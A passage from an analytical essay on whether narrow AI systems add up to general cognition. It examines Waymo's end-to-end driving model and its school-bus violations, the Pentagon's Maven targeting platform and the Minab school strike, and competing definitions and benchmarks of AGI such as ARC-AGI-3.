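where *G* is the Gemini model, *T*₁ the instruction, *T*₂ the recent positions, *V* the video and *O* a list of coordinates for the next few seconds. For object detection, the prompt is a request such as "detect every object in 3D", and the answer is a list of labels, positions and sizes. For road mapping, the answer is a series of points along each lane. Since every task has the same form, one network can train on all of them together.

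Hwang and colleagues trained separate models for path planning, object detection and road mapping, and then one model on all three. The joint model matched or beat the separate ones. This is transfer, in which training on one task improves performance on another, and it makes sense here because all three tasks depend on the layout of the same road. The result provides little evidence of transfer between tasks as far apart as driving and reading mammograms. Hwang and colleagues write that the best mixture of training data depends on how closely the tasks are related, and they call their model, EMMA, a "generalist" only within driving.

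In another experiment, EMMA gave a path and also described the important objects nearby, their behaviour and a general decision, such as keeping its current low speed. Adding these descriptions improved planning by 6.7 per cent. EMMA did about as well when it produced the path before the explanation, so the benefit may have come from learning to produce explanations during training, rather than from reasoning its way to a better path. Waymo generated the training explanations automatically, partly with specialist perception and prediction models, so EMMA learned from the output of narrow systems.

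Knowledge from outside driving seems to have helped too. On nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives, EMMA's predicted positions were on average 0.32 metres from where the human driver went. The same network trained without Gemini's existing parameters was off by 0.37 metres. This counts against premise 4, that one system cannot use what another has learned. However, the benchmark is weak, because Ego-MLP, a simple network that uses the car's motion and ignores the cameras, was off by 0.35 metres.

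Comparing a path with a recording also differs from driving, because the other cars in a recording do not react. Simulating realistic sensor data with cars that do react would have required a lot of computation. EMMA's developers list two further obstacles to putting it in a car. It could not use lidar or radar, which limited how well it could judge distances, and it needed more computing power than conventional models.

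Later work has addressed some of these problems. Waymo released *WOD-E2E* (2025), a dataset for testing end-to-end driving in rare situations. The company's current system pairs a Gemini-trained model with a network that does use lidar and radar. Waymo (2026) also built a simulator, the Waymo World Model, on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. After further training, it could produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road to see how the driving software responds. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

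A specialist system trained only on Waymo's own drives would see few or no examples of elephants. The World Model supplies these examples from general video, so one system passes knowledge to another as practice material. The two systems need not share parameters, which avoids the incompatibility Voss described.

### Stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while children get on or off. Drivers must generally stop and stay stopped, even when travelling the other way on an undivided road. The rule exists because a child may cross in front of the bus, hidden from view.

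In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 similar cases. In one of them, the car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo traced the problem to software that could slow or stop the car for a bus and then let it continue. It updated the software on November 17 and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

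Waymo's school bus violations continued. Austin's school district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, School Transportation News reports, and Atlanta's schools had counted nine by the end of that month, according to Blad. None involved a collision. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and Waymo declined. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the defect, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

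*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes the best-documented case, which happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. An empty Waymo car approached a school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

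The system may have lacked training data. Stopped school buses make up a small share of traffic, and their lights vary. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the district discussed collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" in December. The question to the assistant is consistent with a lack of data, because it suggests that the system connected active signals with waiting but was unsure whether the signals were active. If Waymo's cars have had no citations since March, more data or better software may have been enough.

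The other reading is that the system never understood what the signals were for. A driver who knows that children may be crossing has a reason to wait even when the lights are hard to see, and a stronger one when a student is visibly in the road. A system that has only learned to stop for a pattern of lights may fail whenever the pattern looks different. This would explain why the violations continued after an update meant to end them.

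Illegally passing a school bus is poor evidence that a person or a machine lacks understanding. Drivers in Austin were doing it more than 10,000 times a year, according to a Waymo statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*, and nearly all of them presumably knew what the lights meant. The figure does not show that Waymo's cars behave better than people around buses, though, because it covers far more vehicles than Waymo's fleet and nobody has published how many buses each group encountered.

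A better test would use situations that the training data did not cover, such as a bus whose lights have failed while children cross in front of it. If the car waited for the bus before any child was in its path, it would be using something like the reason for the rule. Without such tests, the public evidence cannot show whether the car does this. For the January 12 case alone, missing data seems the more natural explanation, since the car did stop and a person gave the wrong answer.

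That case also shows the weakness of modular designs. The assistant reduced a street scene to a one-word reply, and the error carried over into the car's path, although the stop arms were still in view. Premise 3 holds that passing results between separate systems does not supply understanding. That was true here even though one of the two was a person, because the reply did not convey what a person could have understood about the scene.

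### What joint training had to work with

Waymo was able to join seeing, predicting and planning because all three contribute to one output, the car's path, and every recorded drive contains examples of all three. If the network misjudges a cyclist's speed, the path will probably be worse, and training can correct the misjudgement. Reading medical scans and driving share no such output. An error about a tumour does not make the car's path worse, so training on drives cannot teach a network to connect the two.

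The result is broader than a lane detector or a pedestrian detector, so premise 1 is false if a "domain" is that small, but the premise still holds if the domain is driving. Waymo adapts the same underlying model to drive, simulate traffic and criticise driving, all for its robotaxi business. Even the knowledge the car takes from Gemini can affect little except where the car goes and how fast. If the vision-language model recognised that another driver was having a seizure, the car might leave more room, as the doctor would, but it could not tell a paramedic what to do next.

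## Identifying targets in war

Whether an armed force may attack a building depends largely on what people use it for, which a picture of the roof may not show. Target identification is therefore harder to judge than reading scans or driving. The claim that AI can "identify targets" may refer to any of three tasks.

Detection means finding where something is, for example by drawing a box around a shape in a satellite image. Identification means working out what it is, such as a barracks or a school. Lawful targeting also requires a judgement about whether the laws of war permit an attack. Those laws allow attacks only on military objectives, and forbid even those attacks if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A correct identification does not always settle whether an attack is lawful. The law normally protects a school, but a school can become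 a military objective if soldiers fire from it.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists finding possible targets, identifying them and "filtering down to the lawful valid targets" as separate stages in a US Army exercise.

### From labelled images to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and began with image recognition. Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. By December 2017, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train the first systems, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*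 (CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is a think tank in Washington.)

Premise 1 describes this early software well. Like the mammography systems, it learns from images and produces a narrow output, in this case a box and a label. It may label a truck correctly, but it has no information about who is driving or why.

The Maven Smart System, the platform that Palantir built around such detectors, puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. The version at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts previously had to consult several disconnected systems, and sometimes compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said they had spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing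 it. The Pentagon's AI chief says in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, that the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026.

Displaying a radar track and a photograph on one map saves an analyst from fetching them from separate systems, but it doesn't combine them into one judgement. A person or program still has to notice when they conflict.

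A language model could in principle do some of that. The platform's language tools have run on Claude, Anthropic's generalist model, which Palantir brought onto classified networks under a partnership announced in November 2024. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, said language models can search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

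Software inside Maven therefore produces output relevant to detection, identification and lawfulness. But a legal justification based on a database entry is reliable only if the entry is accurate. If the entry describes a naval facility, the model may write a sound argument for attacking a naval facility even if something else now stands there.

Claude's place in the platform looks temporary. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

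### Speed and accuracy

The best-known measure of Maven's usefulness is how much it reduces the number of people needed for targeting. In a series of exercises, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting team that many regard as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco reports that the corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 on the Iraq team.

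That is a hundredfold reduction, but the corps achieved it in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets, and its commanders judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. In war, a building may have become a school since it was last photographed, which does not happen with practice targets. Army leaders also hoped the system would let units make 1,000 decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

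Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they describe software that is at least two years old. CSIS says the platform's performance has improved dramatically since the exercises, but gives no newer accuracy rate.

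A single percentage also does not show which kinds of error the software makes. Overlooking a camouflaged tank and labelling a farm lorry as a tank both lower the score, but mislabelling the lorry could lead an army to attack civilians. Camouflage is still a serious problem for such software. Ihor Matviyuk, director of a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are hidden.

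The drop in performance in bad weather is another example of domain shift. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. As with Google's mammography system, people had to discover the problem.

All these figures concern recognising objects. A detector could find every building in a town without producing any information about which ones were schools.

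### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform. One of their strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The research group Airwars identified 157 of the people killed there, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 staff members, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

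The school was on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and was less than 100 yards from a naval base. A wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. The school had its own website.

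None of these press accounts reports that image-recognition software mistook the school for something else. A Centcom record classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that record went into Maven with those of other possible targets. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, thought the missiles had almost certainly flown to the coordinates they were given. A perfect detector would have confirmed that there was a building there. Maven's 60 per cent accuracy rate, often cited in discussions of Minab, is probably irrelevant to what went wrong.

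What the record lacked was the site's current use. Satellite images contained clues to this, but most of them were ambiguous on their own. Naval bases have football pitches and separate entrances too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old record makes a site nine times as likely to be military as to be a school. Suppose also that there are three independent clues, each four times as likely to appear at a school as at a base. The odds that the site is military are then

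9 × (1/4) × (1/4) × (1/4) = 9/64,

or a probability of about 12 per cent. An analyst with only one of the clues would calculate odds of 9 to 4, or 69 per cent, and might reasonably leave the record alone. Three analysts with one clue each could all do so. Someone has to put the clues together before they outweigh the record, and a school's website would count for much more than any of them.

### Who was supposed to connect the evidence

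In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and noted them in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Others reviewed the building several times over the following years, but no one updated the database.

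The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. It holds the national lists of targets and of sites that American forces must not strike. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, said it could not meet current needs. Its replacement is years behind schedule. A Pentagon targeting document revised in April 2026, after the strike, states that "no single interoperable solution has emerged" for connecting the many systems involved.

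Commanders can choose to order a further check called target vetting, in which officials review any new imagery and any disagreement about what a site is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but the school remained on the list.

The Pentagon also used to have specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose work included mapping where civilians were. A 2022 strategy called for this mapping to be done in real time, but the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to Allam (2026) in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory,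 and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the Maven platform's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why anyone expected this. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

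CNN gave a different account in July, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts about old intelligence, and that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to check it again. The two accounts may concern different software or different people. The first suggests that staff trusted a machine too much by waiting for a warning that never came, whereas CNN's suggests that they trusted it too little or were in too much of a hurry to act on its warnings.

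### Machine, data or procedure

The Pentagon could settle some of this but has released very little. Centcom received the results of the investigation in April. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that the full report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to delay it until after the elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not published its findings by November 26. Both chambers of Congress have drafted provisions to force their release.

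Officials have said publicly that the incident is under investigation and that the United States does not target civilians. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, has said that AI helps staff process information while humans decide what to attack and when. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. That month, Centcom declined to discuss AI's role.

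Claude's part in the strike, if it had one, is equally unclear. Anthropic's chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran, and said that a human made the final decision. Amnesty International USA criticised the reply as shifting blame to the military. The reply shows how little a developer may know about how its model is used on a classified network.

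Former military officials told the news site Semafor that the people who supplied Maven with outdated data were to blame, not AI. On the public evidence, this is mostly right. The record was wrong before Maven received it, and it would have been wrong even if planners had used paper maps. Misidentification is also not new. In August 2021, it led to an American drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. The Biden administration responded by building up the civilian-harm teams that Hegseth later cut.

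Maven may still have made the error harder to catch. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes, and the administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the schedule further. When there is less time for each target, someone is less likely to look at a recent photograph and ask about the football pitch. But analysts had reviewed the building several times over the years, presumably in less of a hurry, and left the record unchanged, so extra hours might not have helped unless someone had used them to check whether the record was still accurate.

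Speed also increases the number of mistaken strikes when the error rate stays the same. If one target in 200 is a misidentified civilian site, a force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one such site about every two days, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit about five a day. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies current military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries don't get tools to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

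Old software does not excuse the strike on the school. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A government can't meet its duty to verify targets by buying a platform, particularly from a supplier that says checking the intelligence is someone else's responsibility.

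The Minab strike is weaker evidence than it first appears for premise 3, the claim that passing results between systems does not supply understanding, because the 2019 remark never reached the targeting database. Linking the remark to the database might have been enough to make someone recheck the target, without any deeper understanding in the software. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that software can do part of the checking when it is designed to.

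Target identification systems may detect conflicting evidence about a building only when it is of a kind their designers anticipated. A rule that flags photographs more than two years old would have caught the Minab record, but it would miss a clinic that opened last month in a former barracks. To detect the clinic, a system would have to treat an ambulance at the gate, or a notice on a local website, as evidence that the building's database entry may be wrong.

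## What general cognition requires beyond many skills

Premise 2 holds that general cognition requires understanding that spans domains. Whether that is true depends on what general cognition is, which researchers disagree about. Imagine a box that contains a scan reader, a driving system and a target detector, with a switch that lets only one of them run at a time. The box can find tumours, drive a car or pick out military vehicles in drone images, and it does each job exactly as well as the separate system would.

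Few people would credit the box with general cognition, but their reasons might differ. Adding enough further systems would remove only some of those reasons.

### Performance across many environments

In 2007 Shane Legg, one of the people who coined "AGI", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their score for an agent *π* is

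*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so a complicated environment has a high *K*. The factor 2^(−*K*) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits cut it about a thousandfold.

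The box scores close to zero. Simulating a city street takes a very long program, so driving well on one adds almost nothing to its score. The box would also fail in trivial environments, such as one with two buttons where only one gives a reward, because none of its systems can try both and remember the result.

More specialists would raise the score. Since the weights shrink so quickly, a finite set of specialists for the simplest environments could in principle come close to the maximum. But Legg and Hutter's agent isn't told which environment it is in and has to work that out itself. With the box, whoever turns the switch does this. To do it without a person, a machine would have to explore, detect what earns a reward and act on it, which takes more than a list of skills.

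Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an environment. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, add that no machine with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. More practical definitions use tasks that people do instead of an infinite list of environments. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes a Google DeepMind framework that rates AI systems by how many tasks they can do and how well they do them compared with skilled humans.

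Some researchers think current models already pass a test of this kind. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) start from the idea of a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and look for breadth across domains and depth within them. According to Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, they group the evidence into three tiers: adequate conversation, expert work such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that language models have reached the expert tier, and that few humans go beyond it.

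Chen and colleagues do not consider superhuman skill at one task enough for general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as denying it to a pocket calculator "despite superhuman ability at calculations". They also do not require motor skills, arguing that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence, and they call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias. Daniel Story, a reader of the site, found that charge puzzling, since their own definition is based on what humans can do.

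Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on benchmarks does not establish general intelligence. Benchmarks isolate narrow abilities, developers can train models to do well on them, and the same output can come from very different processes. They cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, and could then do so with new pictures, though nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason flexibly.

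The pigeons show that one skill is poor evidence of generality, but Chen and colleagues argue from many skills in a single system. A more telling example in the reply compares how people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. Their verdicts often matched, so a test that recorded only the verdicts would have missed much of the difference between them. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

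Other parts of the reply are less convincing now. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI proofs of some open problems in mathematics as quick recombinations of known techniques, and noted that a few of the problems had been obscure rather than deep. Since then, Levent Alpöge and Claude have proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was as well known as any problem in mathematics, as Faisal (2026) mentions in *ARC Prize 2026*. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cited an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but productivity depends on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

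The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection in the comments at Daily Nous. A big enough look-up table, with a sensible reply stored for every possible input, would behave like an intelligent person without being intelligent. This refutes any definition of intelligence as behaviour alone, but it does less to undermine behaviour as evidence of intelligence. A table covering every 100-word message in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real machine that copes with questions nobody foresaw must therefore be doing something other than looking up whole answers.

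### Learning something new

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can improve with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. By his measure, if two systems become equally good at a task, the one that needed less built-in knowledge and less practice is more intelligent. A system also scores higher when the task is very different from anything it has practised.

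By this standard the box has no intelligence, because its parameters are fixed, and it would still have none with a million switch positions.

Chen and colleagues don't accept learning efficiency as a requirement. They point out that someone who took ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who took one. But if both then took up Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better. General cognition includes dealing with what one has not yet learned, so Chollet's standard covers something that a list of present skills leaves out.

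The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) to measure this kind of learning. It consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Later levels combine what the player discovered in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

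The score for a completed level is

*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the AI took and *h* is the number a median successful human took. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 per cent. This makes trying everything at random a very poor strategy.

In March 2026 the best models scored between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a typical failure. In one game Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that one action rotated a container and another poured paint. But it never combined these facts to conclude that it had to line up the container before pouring to reproduce the target picture.

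Faisal reports that by the end of the year OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on an adapted one. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes between moves. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap for the previous version, which scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. On the adapted setup, that version used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

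ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games using only its own notes. The adapted setup still seems the fairer comparison with people, who do not forget their reasoning after every move. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts settings that are available to all of a provider's customers and were not developed for the test. He rules out software that contains knowledge of the games.

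A better reason for caution is that developers have known the format since March and could have trained models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, which had raised the record on the standard setup from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent. On a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when one of the games combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra may or may not have the same weakness.

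Even with that reservation, the best models can now learn small, self-contained games about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize does not call this AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games are also designed to exclude knowledge of medicine, traffic or any other subject. A machine can therefore do very well on the leading test of efficient learning without connecting what it knows about different domains.

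Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, also judge intelligence by the speed of learning, but think generality is the wrong goal. They regard humans as specialists who feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. One example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player ever but is easily beaten by a modern computer. They also cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. They argue that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. Their alternative is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to exceed people at any human task and to learn useful tasks that people cannot do.

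Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already replied to LeCun that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He seems to be right. Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are not good at everything, but he can also hold a conversation, which a chess program cannot. The theorem also has limited force because it averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn. The problems people care about arise in the same physical world and share a good deal of structure.

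The point about proteins and laundry is stronger, because a specialist will often beat a generalist of the same cost at the specialist's own task, as Voss said of Go programs. That is a reason to build specialists, and Goldfeder and colleagues suggest combining them where necessary. But it is not a defence of the box, which fails both their standard and Chollet's because it cannot adapt to anything.

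### A human profile of abilities

Another approach is to list the abilities that make up human intelligence and test a machine on each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests ten abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of human test results. A score of 100 per cent is the human level.

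GPT-5 scored 57 per cent, according to Todd. It was close to human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it in speed, memory, and visual and auditory processing. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the score is out of date. The uneven profile still shows that a model can look like an expert in conversation while lacking abilities that nearly every adult has.

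The box might score a little for vision and would score nothing for reading or memory. A box with ten specialists, one for each ability, could score far higher. Because the profile adds up scores for separate abilities, a machine could in principle reach a high total without being able to use those abilities together.

Psychologists have a further reason for calling human intelligence general. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a common factor, *g*, to account for it. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, the share of the variation that one common factor accounts for is

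(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If every pair of four tests correlates at 0.9, the first principal component accounts for 92.5 per cent of the variance in standardised scores. If the tests are unrelated, it still accounts for 25 per cent, because each test contributes a quarter of the total variance. In human test results, the share is typically between 40 and 60 per cent.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied this method to 39 AI models released between 2019 and 2025, with 14 benchmarks as the mental tests. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main results use either four benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming) or those four plus a set of PhD-level science questions. The table gives the share of the variation explained by the common factor.

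| Models included | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | Too few models |
| All periods | 93% (22 models) | 90% (19 models) |
| All periods, after removing the trend over time | 81% (22 models) | 77% (19 models) |

The fall from 92 to 64 per cent is the most striking result and the least reliable, because four models are too few for a statistical test. Krakauer puts more weight on the fall from 92 to 77 per cent, and attributes it to companies specialising their models, for example in programming or step-by-step reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but each group had only seven models. Benchmarks also distinguish less well between models as scores approach the maximum. The small differences that remain are partly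 noise, which lowers correlations even if the models are no less general.

Krakauer also subtracts the common factor and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce nearly the same average by itself. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, removing it forces each model's leftover scores to add up to roughly zero, so the correlations between leftover scores on different tests must average about −1/4. Which pairs stay positive may still be informative. Competition mathematics remains positively correlated with PhD-level science, and school arithmetic with programming.

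A strong common factor appears in other data too. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found one that accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in performance. Epoch AI, a research group, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 within a category. *Defining Intelligence* describes AGI as a reflection of the variation that AI systems' scores share.

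However, such a factor describes differences between models, and it can be strong even when the parts inside each model are not connected. Suppose ten companies each sell a box containing four specialist models and a switch that chooses between them. The richer the company, the better the training data it buys for all four specialists. Scores on the four tests would then be almost perfectly correlated across the ten boxes, producing a very strong common factor, yet no specialist would use anything another had learned. For the same reason, a weaker factor does not show that models have become less able to connect what they know.

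### Using several domains at once

Simon's example of Sally and her blocks points to integration, the ability to use knowledge from several domains in one judgement. The box lacks this ability because its switch lets only one system run at a time. If another driver has a seizure while the driving system is on, the box cannot use any medical knowledge it contains.

Adding more specialists to a box that switches between them would not connect their domains. With 100 specialists, there would be 4,950 pairs of domains, all unconnected. Engineers could add a specialist for each useful combination, such as medicine and driving, but 30 domains have more than a billion possible combinations. Although most would never matter, nobody can list in advance the ones that will.

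| Standard | Box with three systems | Box with many more systems and a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Performance across many environments | Fails, because it can do too few tasks | Could pass, if something sets the switch correctly |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | Fails, because nothing in it learns | Fails for the same reason |
| Human profile of abilities | Fails, because it lacks most of them | Could score highly on abilities tested one at a time |
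| Integration across domains | Fails, because only one system runs at a time | Fails for the same reason |

Integration is also the hardest of these standards to measure. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that researchers should examine a system's internal organisation, such as whether it represents sight and sound in a shared form. They object that benchmark scores mix up ability with exposure, since a model may fail because it wasn't trained on the material, or succeed because it was. But they concede that they have no independent measure of interconnectedness, the quality they expect to emerge from the right organisation. Researchers can more easily test whether a model solves problems that need knowledge from two domains.

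Defining general cognition as integration makes premise 2 true by definition, but gives people who define the term differently no reason to accept it. If general cognition means matching a human profile of separately tested abilities, the premise is false, since a machine could do that without connecting those abilities. If it means efficient learning, the premise also looks false, at least in games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but it may be true of learning a real job. For example, a nurse who trains to drive an ambulance already knows why a patient with a spinal injury needs a smooth ride.

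If general cognition means breadth of performance, whether premise 2 is true depends on which tasks count. If each task belongs to a single domain, the premise is false. But Chen and colleagues want a system that can do almost everything people can do with their minds, and Tomašev and colleagues want one that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Many of those tasks cross domains. People keep their distance from a driver who looks ill, and they realize that a barracks with an ambulance at the gate may have become a clinic. Since no switch can cover such cases one by one, a machine that handles them reliably must in some way use knowledge from one domain in another.

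On that reading, premise 2 is a substantive claim and probably true. It requires only that a machine can handle problems that cross domains, including ones its designers did not foresee. Simon might reply that such a machine could still lack Sally's understanding, but he would then need to explain what evidence could show this, other than how the machine handles such problems.

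## Connecting systems by passing results between them

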